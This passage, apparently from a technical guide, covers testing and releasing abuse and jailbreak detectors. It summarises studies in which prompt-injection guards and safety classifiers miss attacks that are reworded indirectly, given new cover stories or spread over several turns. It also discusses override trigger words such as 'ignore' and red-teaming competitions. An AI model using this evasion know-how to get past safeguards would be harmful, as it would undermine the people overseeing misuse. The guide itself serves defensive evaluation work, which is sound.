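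*Unraveling the Web of Disinformation* (2024) reported a more hopeful result on similar data. After training on a single campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, its system found 24,247 of the 25,667 accounts in all the other campaigns (about 94%) and wrongly flagged at most 11 of 629 ordinary accounts. But this was the best result from many training campaigns, selected after the results were known, and a company can't choose which attacker it catches first. The system did poorly when it trained on a campaign with only three accounts.

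Two studies of deceptive web pages each held out ten campaigns, one at a time, and tested classifiers on screenshots of the held-out pages. *SENet* (2024) detected about 92% or more of the pages in nine campaigns at a false-positive rate of 1%, but flagged only 11 of 60 pages in the other. *PP3D* (2025) detected at least 99% in all ten. Pages from different campaigns often imitate the same things, such as a software download, so a new campaign may look much like an old one.

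A detector of attempts to extract an AI system's hidden instructions has the smallest gap. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left each of four families of attack out of training in turn and reports an average recall of 99.98%, with no false positives. All four families have the same narrow aim, so they may have more in common than two data thieves do. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the training ones, so the zero false-positive rate applies only to harmless text similar to that used in training.

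These results suggest that the gap depends on how similar new attackers are to old ones. That similarity will differ between fraud, hacking and propaganda, so a company needs a separate archive test for each.

### How much a few actors can prove

Suppose a company's held-out test contains 600 conversations, 50 from each of 12 actors, and the detector's recall is 80%. The 95% margin of error would be about three percentage points if the conversations were independent, but it is wider because a detector that recognises one of an actor's conversations will probably recognise the others.

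Medical and educational researchers have the same difficulty with patients from one clinic or students from one class. They measure it with the intra-cluster correlation, *ρ*, which here becomes an intra-actor correlation. It is 0 if an actor's conversations are no more alike than those of different actors, and 1 if the detector catches either all or none of them. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the sample size a study needs:

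design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

where *m* is the number of conversations per actor. With 50 conversations each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 49 = 15.7. Dividing 600 by 15.7 gives 38, so the test has only as much information as 38 independent conversations. The margin of error is about 13 points, and the true recall could be anywhere from 67% to 93%.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. According to the same guide, most values in practice fall between 0 and 0.20, although the range is very wide. At 0.1, the 600 conversations would count as about 100 independent ones. But an attacker who pastes the same script all day probably produces more uniform results than a class of students, so a company should estimate the correlation from its own archive. When actors have different numbers of conversations, the guide suggests using the average for *m* if the numbers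 vary little, and the largest for a cautious answer.

More conversations from the same people soon add little. With a correlation of 0.3, each actor can contribute at most as much information as 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent conversations, so twelve actors can supply at most 40. Keeping 10 conversations from each would give 32, and 24 actors with 10 conversations each would give 65. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026), a study of detectors for drone radio signals, likewise concludes that when recordings are cut into segments, the number of independent recordings determines how reliable the estimate is.

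A company may only want to know what share of actors its detector would miss altogether. Suppose the detector catches all 20 held-out actors in a test. If the true share missed were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 13.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the share missed is 13.9%. Even if the detector missed no one, the test would need at least 59 actors to bring the bound below 5%.

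Even that calculation assumes that the archive is a random sample of attackers, but the archive contains only those the company discovered, some through an earlier version of the same detector. The attackers who stayed hidden are probably harder to detect, so the bound is too optimistic.

The company also has to define "caught" before it runs the test. The phrase detector in the invented incident flagged 6% of Actor B's conversations. If those flags were independent, the detector would have a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 50 conversations, and the first flag would come in about the seventeenth on average. If one flag counts as catching him, the detector would probably catch B, but perhaps after he has stolen the data. Recording the number of conversations before the first flag distinguishes late catches from early ones.

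### Comparing the old and new detectors

Engineers should compare the two detectors' recall using a separate threshold for each, chosen so that both flag the same share of harmless conversations. A single threshold could be misleading because a score of 0.8 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.8 from another.

AUC can't replace this comparison, because it averages over every possible threshold, including those that would produce more false alarms than reviewers could handle. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activity, on four models and twelve kinds of attack. One detector had an AUC of 0.918 on one kind of attack but caught only 0.2% of those attacks at a false-positive rate of about 5%. At a stricter 1%, no detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average. Small differences in the false-positive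 rate can also change recall a great deal. In one case, recall rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%, so a comparison at only roughly matched rates could favour either detector.

The harmless conversations used to set the threshold should come from recent real traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold for 5% false positives on a tidy collection of written instructions, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the model. Attack scores can shift too. *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (2026) held out whole sources of malicious email, and its classifier ranked messages about as well as in a random split, with an average AUC of 0.71 against 0.73. But at the default threshold it caught only 29% of the emails in one source, which contained only malicious emails. AUC can't be computed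 for that source, or for A's conversations on their own, because it also needs harmless examples.

The set of harmless conversations used to choose the threshold also has to be large. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about ten of 10,000 harmless conversations score above the threshold, too few to place it accurately. With 100,000 there are about 100, and the true rate will probably lie between 0.08% and 0.12%. Engineers should then check the rate on a second sample. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen released detectors of instructions hidden in data. Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless text used for the results, and acknowledges that this makes the detectors look better than they are.

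Liu's results also show that choosing a detector by its score on somebody else's test can mislead. At a false-positive rate of 1%, one detector caught 95.1% of the attacks in one public benchmark and 2.1% in another. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete inputs from the first benchmark. Before comparing detectors on past incidents, a company should check that none of the detectors was trained on those incidents.

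This is a particular problem for the old detector, which was trained on the archive and so will have high recall on past incidents because it has already seen them. To find out whether A's data helps, engineers need to train two new detectors for each held-out actor, one with A's conversations and one without, leaving the held-out actor's conversations out of both. They can then compare the two detectors on each actor. If the detector trained on A's data does better on nine of 12 actors and worse on three, that is only weak evidence that the data helps, because tossing a coin for each actor would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. A split of ten to two or more uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

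The comparison should include actors with other aims, because a change that improves detection of one attack can worsen detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of a detector's reference examples with examples of an attack it had been missing. With one model, recall on that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average recall on the other eleven kinds of attack fell from 78.5% to 72.7%, a loss that a test on the target attack alone would not have shown. With another model, the same change reduced recall on the other kinds from 47% to under 10% and didn't improve recall on the target attack.

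### When the archive is small

A new kind of abuse may have one or two known actors, or only A. *Phantomware* (2026) gives an idea of how hard it is to predict a detector's performance when it has so few examples to learn from. It trained a malware detector 57 times, each time with only five samples from a different family of malware and about 44,500 samples from other families. For 34 of the families, the detector caught all ten of the newest samples. For the other 23, it missed between one and nine.

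With fewer than about five attackers, the company should list the result for each one instead of an average. Baygin and colleagues warn that leaving out one centre at a time gives very uncertain estimates when there are few centres, and the same is true of attackers. The company can also add incidents with related aims to the test, such as other network intrusions for data theft. These are a harder test than a new data thief would be, so a good score is encouraging, but a poor one doesn't prove that the update failed.

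Paid testers can also stand in for unseen attackers. Each should receive only the aim, because anybody who reads A's conversations first is likely to imitate him. Ten testers who each write their own cover story count as ten actors, however many conversations each one writes. Testers may still be more alike than real attackers, especially if they all work for the same firm.

The easiest source of new attackers is the next incident. Before anyone trains on the recovered conversations, engineers can run the current detector over them and record the result. After ten incidents, the company has ten clean tests that needed no extra training. Engineers should also record how the company found each case, since cases from outside tips or public reports are the fairest test.

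A small archive also becomes less reliable as a test with repeated use. If engineers try 30 versions of an update on the same five incidents and keep the best, they have fitted their choice to those five actors, even though no version trained on the actor it was tested on. They can avoid this by setting aside one or two incidents until the final version is ready, but they can use each of those incidents only once.

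## Testing with reworded attacks and with harmless look-alikes

A held-out actor test can show that a retrained detector misses new attackers, but not why. In the invented archive, the detector caught only 10% of Actor E's conversations, and E may have differed from the other data thieves in language, pretext and phrasing at once. Engineers can separate these differences by changing one thing at a time in an attack they already know. To test for false alarms, they keep the wording of an abusive conversation but give it a harmless aim.

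### Functional tests

Software engineers often test a program by giving it inputs whose correct outputs they know, without examining its code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this idea to language software in CheckList, a method with three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the city named in a complaint about an airline, and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a particular direction. For example, adding an insult to the complaint shouldn't make it score as more positive.

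One commercial sentiment classifier failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped one place name for another. CheckList helped the team behind another commercial model find new bugs, even though they had already tested it extensively. In a separate trial, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 such tests for hate speech detectors. Eighteen cover different ways of expressing hate, and 11 cover harmless text that resembles it. Each harmless example contrasts with a hateful one, with as few changes as possible. Three of the four detectors tested were right on at most 13% of negated hateful statements, such as a sentence saying that nobody in a group deserves to die. The fourth, a commercial product called SiftNinja, was right on 96% of them. But it also caught no more than 10% of the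 statements that insulted or dehumanised a group, so it did well on harmless text mainly because it flagged very little. The harmless tests alone would have made it look like the best of the four.

### A graded set of variants

For abuse detection, engineers can arrange the variants by how far each one moves from what the attacker wrote.

| Variant | What changes | What a miss suggests |
|---|---|---|
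| Observed text | Nothing | The training failed |
| Light paraphrase | A few words and the order of sentences | The detector relies on exact phrases |
| Same pretext in new words | All the wording | It relies on the attacker's vocabulary |
| New pretext for the same aim | The cover story and the wording | It relies on the cover story |
| Another language | The language | The training data covered too few languages |
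| Aim spread over several turns | The aim emerges gradually | It judges each message separately |

The observed text comes from the training set, so a high score on it proves little, but that score is the baseline for the others. Suppose the company retrains its detector on Actor A's conversations and sets the old and new thresholds so that both versions flag the same share of harmless traffic. The results in this example are invented.

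| Test | Recall before | Recall after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed text | 40% | 99% | 59 points |
| Same pretext in new words | 35% | 71% | 36 points |
| New pretext | 33% | 36% | 3 points |

The gain on a new pretext is about 5% of the gain on the observed text. All the variants ask for the stolen records, so a detector that had learned to recognise the theft would have kept most of its improvement. Instead, 23 of the 59 points depended on A's exact wording and another 33 on his cover story. The old detector did almost as well on the new pretexts as on the observed text, so greater difficulty doesn't explain the smaller gain.

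Even the 3 points may be noise. If the test has 100 variants with a new pretext, the retrained detector might catch eight that the old one missed and miss five that the old one caught. If the two detectors were equally good at catching such variants, those 13 would split at least that unevenly about 58% of the time.

A test translated from English may not work in another language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extended the hate speech tests to ten languages, dropped two of the original tests because most of the languages had no equivalent, and adapted the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. A fluent speaker should therefore write the variants in other languages, or at least correct them. When a variant spreads the attacker's aim over several turns, the abusive label applies to the whole conversation. Engineers should score the conversation after every message and record when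 the detector first flags it.

Variants should also be as long as real conversations, because a test made of single sentences can miss failures that appear in longer text. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), of the contract-review company Ivo AI, tested eleven prompt-injection guards in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*. These guards are classifiers that look for instructions planted in material an AI system reads, and the test material was legal contracts. One guard recognised three of four blunt instructions on their own, but flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained them.

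### Writing the variants and checking their aim

People or a language model can write the test variants, but the model that wrote the training variants shouldn't, because the detector may have learned to recognise that model's style instead of the abuse. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) trained simple detectors on text from one language model and tested them on text from another. The AUC was 0.95 for two models of the same family and 0.52, barely better than guessing, for two unrelated ones. The detectors relied on word frequencies and some of the models were small and old, so the effect may be weaker for a modern classifier.

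The writer should also not see the training variants. Heimann and colleagues had a language model write new attack texts without showing it their originals. Most guards did about as well on the new texts, but two did much worse. One of the two had caught 29 of 280 harmful sentences in an earlier test, and 28 of those 29 were a single kind of instruction. The new texts included the same kind of instruction, worded differently, so the guard had probably learned the phrasing.

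Engineers should finish the set of variants before running any detector on it, or they may keep the ones that give the result they hoped for. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) fixed its edits in advance. It also grouped its 64 test cases by the 58 interactions they came from when estimating uncertainty, because variants of one conversation tend to succeed or fail together.

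As with training variants, rewording can remove the abusive aim, and a detector that correctly leaves the result unflagged is then counted as missing an attack. If 20% of the variants have become harmless, a perfect detector would have a measured recall of 80%. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models (2026)* describes a procedure that engineers could adapt. One model rewrites the text or marks it as impossible to rewrite. A separate model checks the result, given only the input, the rewrite and the target. If the rewrite fails, a stronger model corrects it once, and the researchers discard it if it fails again.

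Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, checked whether reworded requests still got harmful answers, much as Sharma and colleagues did. He took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and produced indirect, direct and blunt versions of each. Two language models and two human annotators checked that the intent hadn't changed. He then had a target model answer the indirect versions and graded the answers against the original requests. Among the 344 requests that the model refused when they were blunt but answered in a softer version, two automated graders both found a harmful answer for 297 (86%).

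People should still read a sample of such answers. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of harm that someone could act on. Checking can also bias the set, because it removes whatever the writer can't or won't produce. Karne's rewriting model refused to rewrite the most sensitive categories, so he left them out. A company would need trusted people to write the variants for those categories.

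### Guard models on reworded and unseen attacks

All four text guards that Karne tested flagged far fewer requests when the wording was indirect. He set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat.

| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard (Allen AI) | 54% | 88% | 99% |
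| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The target model, Gemma-4-31B, answered 12 of the requests when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. The guards were weakest on the indirect requests, where they were most needed, and their recall on the 340 that the model answered ranged from 4% to 55%. Combining several guards barely helped because they tended to miss the same requests. A company should report recall separately for the variants that its own model answers, because catching a request that the model would refuse anyway adds little protection.

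*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on published prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Pretexts were a large part of the problem. On 28 prompts that presented the request as ordinary corporate business, the guards were wrong 96.8% of the time, and the best guard caught only a quarter.

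The size of the fall is uncertain, because nearly all the new prompts were harmful while the published set included hundreds of harmless chats, and the study's prompt counts don't all add up. Young recommends judging guards by how little they lose on new prompts, but the two that lost least, at 6.5 and 9.9 points, were right on only about two-thirds of the harmless prompts, compared with 88% or more for the others. A guard that flags more prompts overall will also catch more new attacks, so a small loss may not mean it recognises abuse better.

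*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger fall. One prompt-injection guard had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 examples it hadn't seen. The unseen examples were harmful requests from a benchmark, not the planted instructions the guard was built to find, so the change of task may explain part of the fall.

Rewording can also change a guard's verdict when nobody is trying to evade it. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased AI replies and scored them with six guards. Depending on the guard, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for 36% to 75% of the replies it had confidently scored as unsafe. Testing more paraphrases per reply would raise these figures. The same small model wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning, so some paraphrases probably changed it.

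They then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score, which reduced reversals. One version of the training did this partly by making the guards call nearly everything safe, and accuracy fell. An invariance test alone therefore can't show that a detector works, because a detector that flags nothing passes it. The best version also raised accuracy, but results were mixed on styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. On these styles, Llama Guard reversed fewer of its confident "unsafe" verdicts but more of its confident "safe" ones (10.0%, up from 6.5%).

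### What retraining does to both kinds of error

Karne also ran the closest published equivalent of the invented Actor A experiment. He fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on others. The table gives recall on 105 indirect requests that the target model answered, followed by false-positive rates on three kinds of harmless prompt. The last column uses XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

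| Training data | Recall | Ordinary prompts | Indirect wording | Alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests as first written | 42% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| The same, plus hard harmless prompts | 4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

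The second row resembles retraining directly on the conversations from an incident. Recall improved, and the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts fell by more than half. An engineer who looked only at those figures would have released the new version without seeing that it flagged about 34 times as many of the harmless prompts with alarming words. Training on harmful requests in all three wordings raised recall to 98%, but the guard then treated indirect wording itself as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of that error.

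The hard harmless prompts in the third row came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Training on them nearly eliminated the guard's recall. Karne argues that OR-Bench prompts are indirect requests close to harmful subjects, which is also how people phrase many persuasive attacks, so the guard learned to discount that style. The earlier advice to train on look-alikes therefore holds only if the abusive examples also include the style that the look-alikes share with abuse. Engineers should measure recall on new pretexts again after adding look-alikes.

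Another version added harmless requests containing alarming words, in all three wordings, and a penalty for changing the original guard's scores on harmless text. It halved the errors on alarming words to 4.8%, with recall at 88%. All these results come from single English requests, so they don't test the last two kinds of variant in the graded set.

### Human testers

Attackers who can adapt usually defeat defences that pass fixed tests, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found for defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Red-teamers, who attack a system on its owner's behalf, add creativity and subject knowledge, and they change their approach when they see how the defence responds. The study ran a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, in which competitors could watch the AI agent's reasoning and actions. Real attackers usually see much less, so a company may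 want to test both with and without that feedback.

Red-teaming can also measure how much work an attack takes. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid workers tried to make GPT-5-Mini break its instructions, with a bonus for each success. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the researchers trained the model to resist and on 11.7% afterwards, even though their average number of attempts per task rose from 33 to 52. The study tested a model's resistance, not a classifier, but the same measure works for a detector. A company can record how many attempts a tester needs to complete the abusive task without a flag, and how many flags the account collects on the way, since a real attacker might lose the account at the first flag.

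Engineers should keep some of the testers' new pretexts out of the next training set so that they can test the next version on pretexts it wasn't trained on.

### Look-alike pairs that differ only in aim

A look-alike pair consists of an abusive conversation and a harmless one that matches it as closely as possible in subject, wording and length. For Actor A, the user in the abusive conversation might ask for help copying staff records to sell, while the user in the harmless one asks for help copying the same records to a backup that the company's administrator maintains. The detector is right on a pair only if it flags the abusive conversation and not the harmless one. If it flags 95% of the abusive conversations and 90% of the harmless ones, its recall is high, but it can be right on at most 10% of the pairs.

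The difference in aim between an attack and its harmless look-alike has to appear somewhere in the conversation. Otherwise the pair belongs in a test of account signals or human review. In *Membrane* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, a language model wrote harmless counterparts to harmful requests, and people then checked them.

Heimann and colleagues tested pairs more systematically. They built 504 sentences by combining six purposes, five of them harmful, with different forms of address, phrasing and subject, then compared how often each guard flagged the harmful purposes and the harmless one. For nine of the eleven guards, the difference was under ten percentage points, so these guards responded mostly to how an instruction was phrased. Two general language models given a written test to apply, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had differences of 94 and 98 points. But when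 the researchers placed the harmless instruction inside whole contracts, Haiku flagged it more than 80% of the time, while Opus avoided this mistake. Pairs of short sentences therefore need a second test at realistic length.

### Detectors that react to trigger words

Some guards flag harmless text because it contains a word common in attacks. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) measures this with a test set called NotInject. Li and Liu compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts to list candidate trigger words, which a language model and three people with security expertise narrowed to 113, such as "ignore". A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words, and people reviewed them. Four open-source prompt-injection guards wrongly flagged more than 40% of the sentences. One guard treated a question about ignoring a warning in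 some code as an attack.

Broader safety guards do better on the same test. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5% and Llama Guard 4's from zero to 2.7%, while Google's ShieldGemma flagged none. These results don't show that the problem has gone away, because the broader guards look for harmful subjects and should be less likely to react to a word like "ignore". In November 2026, four of the eleven prompt-injection guards that Heimann and colleagues tested still flagged between 61% and 92% of 683 ordinary commercial contracts.

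Part of that rate comes from the length of the documents. Most of the guards read a contract in pieces, and one flagged piece was enough to flag the contract. The same happens when a detector scores every message in a conversation. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of messages and its errors are independent, it will flag about 4.9% of harmless 50-message conversations. A company should therefore measure the false-positive rate on the unit its reviewers receive.

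Li and Liu also describe a quick check for trigger words. They ran each item in the classifier's vocabulary through it alone and listed those it scored as attacks, which must be errors because a single word can't be an attack. After retraining on Actor A, engineers could do the same with each word and short phrase in his conversations and compare the scores with the old detector's. The check can't find shortcuts based on formatting or the order of steps.

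The harmless sentences should resemble the product's real traffic if the test is to measure how often trigger words cause errors in practice. *CAPTURE* (2025) places trigger words in harmless requests written for particular uses, such as programming or questions about films. For Actor A, suitable texts would include penetration-test reports, training material for security staff and messages from administrators moving databases.

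### False alarms when abuse is rare

Suppose a larger platform handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 involve data theft. A detector with 90% recall finds 90 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only 0.9% of its flags are correct (90 out of 10,090). At a rate of 0.001%, it flags about 100 harmless conversations, and about 47% of its flags are correct (90 out of 190).

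The share of look-alikes in the traffic can matter more than the false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations. If 20,000 of the 10 million conversations are legitimate security work and the detector flags 10% of these, it raises 2,000 false alarms a day on them. Even if it flags only 0.001% of other harmless conversations, about 4% of its flags will be right. To predict the length of its review queue, the company needs both the 10%, which it can measure with the look-alike test, and the 20,000, which it can estimate from a sample of real traffic.

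A company can't confirm a false-positive rate as low as 0.001% with a small test set. If a detector flags none of *n* harmless conversations, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is about 3/*n*, so the company would need about 300,000 harmless conversations with no flags. Most published results use far looser thresholds. Karne's guards flagged 1% of harmless prompts, which would mean 100,000 false alarms a day on this platform. Their recall at a 0.001% false-positive rate would probably be much lower.

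AUC almost completely hides this problem. It is the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, and the part of the curve below a false-positive rate of 0.1% can contribute at most 0.001 to it. A detector that catches nothing below that rate and everything above it has an AUC of 0.999, but it would be useless to this platform, which can only tolerate false-positive rates below 0.1%.

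*Beyond AUROC*, by Tehabsim and colleagues, found less extreme versions of this in real detectors. On Llama-3, one detector had an average AUC of 0.962 across twelve kinds of attack, but its average recall was 74% at a nominal false-positive rate of 5% and only 17% at 1%. Averages across attacks also hide failures on particular kinds of attack. At the 5% setting, 11 of 16 combinations of detector and model caught under 20% of at least one kind of attack on which their AUC was 0.85 or more. A company should therefore report recall for each kind of attack and each kind of variant, at the threshold it intends to use.

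The result of a single training run can also be misleading. One of the detectors compares each prompt with a bank of reference examples. When the researchers repeatedly chose the bank at random and kept the test prompts fixed, the detector's recall on one attack ranged from 0% to 100%, although the average AUC hardly changed when they varied the random choices. Engineers who retrain on an incident should repeat the training with several random seeds and look at the worst result as well as the average.

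A slower model can reread what the classifier flags, as Safety Reasoner does at OpenAI, so the classifier doesn't have to reach a 0.001% false-positive rate alone. If the second model clears 99% of the 10,000 false alarms and keeps 95% of the real cases, reviewers receive about 100 false alarms and 86 real cases. Heimann and colleagues tested this arrangement with Opus checking everything that Haiku flagged. Opus removed all the false alarms, including those on the harmless planted instructions, without losing any recall, and the combination cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus for everything. But they tested it on only 683 clean contracts, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.44%, or about 44,000 false alarms a day on a platform of this size.

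## Releasing the retrained model and watching for drift

A retrained detector that passes its tests can still fail on live traffic, which contains kinds of harmless conversation that nobody thought to include in a test set. Attackers will also keep adapting after the release. So a company needs a release procedure that limits the damage from a bad update, and a way to notice when a good one stops working.

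### Criteria written before the results

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the safeguards of leading AI models, has published general guidance on evaluating safeguards. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they have in mind and what they assume. The next steps are to list the safeguards, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI also recommends that third parties gather some of the evidence or assess it. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues for setting thresholds on the measurements, so that it is clear how they lead to decisions about deployment.

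The guidance covers a company's safeguards as a whole, but the same order suits a single classifier. People who have spent two weeks on an update will tend to find reasons to release it, so they should write the criteria before anybody sees a result. For the update after Actor A, the criteria might look like this, with old and new detectors flagging the same share of harmless traffic:

| Measurement | Release only if |
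|---|---|
| Average recall on held-out actors | At least 5 points higher than the old detector's |
| Recall on new pretexts | The gain is at least half the gain on Actor A's own text |
| Recall on each older kind of abuse | No more than 5 points lower |
| False-positive rate on security look-alikes | No higher than the old detector's |
| False-positive rate on live traffic | At most 0.1% |

The numbers are only examples. The retrained detector in the earlier test with graded variants would fail the second criterion, because it gained 59 points on A's text but only 3 on new pretexts. An engineer who saw the 59-point gain first might not have thought to set that criterion.

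The company should also decide in advance what happens after a partial failure. For example, a detector that fails only on look-alikes might be allowed to send conversations to reviewers but not to block replies. Someone who didn't train the detector should make the decision.

### Checking older kinds of abuse

Training on data theft can lower recall on fraud or propaganda, so each older kind of abuse needs its own test set. With many test sets, some will show a fall by chance. Suppose there are ten, and engineers block the release if any of them shows a drop so large that chance would produce it only 5% of the time. Even if the new detector is as good as the old one, they will block it about 40% of the time. If they repeat any failed test on a second set of conversations, and block the release only if that test fails again, the chance of wrongly blocking it falls to about 2.5%.

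Engineers should also compare the two detectors conversation by conversation. If the old detector catches 90 of 100 fraud conversations and the new one catches 88, the new one may have missed two that the old one caught, or it may have missed ten and caught eight others. If it missed ten, someone should read them, since they may all come from one actor or involve one kind of fraud.

### A trial that takes no action

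In the next stage the new detector scores live traffic without acting on it, while the old detector continues to do the work. Engineers choose the new threshold from these scores and then look at the conversations on which the two detectors disagree. On the platform with a million conversations a day, the results might be:

| Flagged by | Conversations a day | Abusive | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
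| Both detectors | 900 | 135 | 765 |
| Old detector only | 260 | 25 | 235 |
| New detector only | 300 | 40 | 260 |

The new detector finds 175 abusive conversations a day, compared with 160 for the old one, and raises 25 more false alarms. Its recall is about 9% higher in relative terms, however much abuse both detectors missed. Reviewers shouldn't know which detector flagged a conversation, and they should act on any abuse they find. The trial should last at least a week, because weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic.

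The trial can't show how attackers will respond, since nothing has changed for them yet. It also can't reveal kinds of abuse that neither detector flags.

### Staged release and a way back

The new detector can then act on 1% of accounts, then 10%, and finally all of them. Engineers should assign each account to either the old or the new detector, and keep linked accounts on the same one. If they assigned conversations at random instead, an attacker could retry a blocked request until it reached the other detector.

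On the same platform, 1% of accounts produce about 10,000 conversations a day, of which about two are abusive. Two a day is too few to measure recall, but 10,000 conversations are enough to reveal a faulty release through its false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector should flag about ten harmless conversations a day, and chance alone would raise that to 20 or more on only about one day in 300.

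The old detector should keep running silently until the release is complete, so the company can return to it within minutes. Engineers should save its threshold, written policy and rules along with the model, because nobody has tested the old model with a new threshold. If false alarms pass an agreed limit, the person on duty should be able to switch back without calling a meeting. The team should rehearse the switch once before the release.

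Switching back to the previous model doesn't undo a faulty detector's mistakes. If every flag includes the detector's version number, the company can find the customers it wrongly banned and remove the faulty labels from its training data.

A full release is also a good time to review the narrow rules, which should already have expiry dates. For a couple of weeks, engineers can compare the matches from the rule for A's phrase with the classifier's flags. If the classifier catches every match that reviewers confirm as abuse, the company can delete the rule early. If it misses some, those are new conversations by A that the retrained classifier can't recognise, and the company should find out why before the rule expires.

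### How a fixed detector aged over ten months

The best public evidence on how quickly a misuse detector goes out of date concerns jailbreaks. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak texts and voted on them. For each day, the researchers drew ten texts at random, favouring those with many or quickly rising votes, and combined each with a harmful request. Most of the other jailbreaks came from online forums.

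A detector based on a small Llama model was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then tried retraining the detector every week in two ways. The first used correct human labels for everything seen so far, which would be far too expensive in practice. The second was self-labelling, in which the current detector labels the week's prompts and engineers retrain it on those labels as if they were correct. The table shows recall over the whole period, averaged over ten runs.

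| Detector | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-labelling worked as well as human labelling and needed no human labels after the first month. Piet and colleagues attribute this to jailbreaks changing slowly. New ones were similar enough to old ones that the detector's guesses were nearly always right.

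The result depended on the first training set. When that set covered one week instead of a month, the self-labelling detector couldn't reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its recall was 97.5%, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector that was never retrained. At 0.3%, its recall was still higher than that detector's, at 97.3% to 95.5%, but retraining on human labels gave 99.8% at both rates.

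A half-point difference in a single run could be noise, but several variations showed the same pattern. After a one-week start, retraining monthly or every two months lowered recall at the 1% setting to 96.7% and 96.3% respectively. After a one-month start, retraining only on the half of the data about which the detector was least certain gave 97.8%. This takes less computing, but it also selects the prompts that the detector is most likely to have labelled wrongly. When the researchers kept the language model fixed and retrained only a small classifier on top of it, self-labelling lowered recall from 96.4% to 95.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.9%.

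A company that has just discovered a new kind of abuse is much closer to the one-week start than to the one-month start. It may have many conversations, but they come from one actor, so the detector's first predictions about other actors will often be wrong. Retraining on those predictions will reinforce the detector's mistakes.

### Repeated texts and unfamiliar attacks

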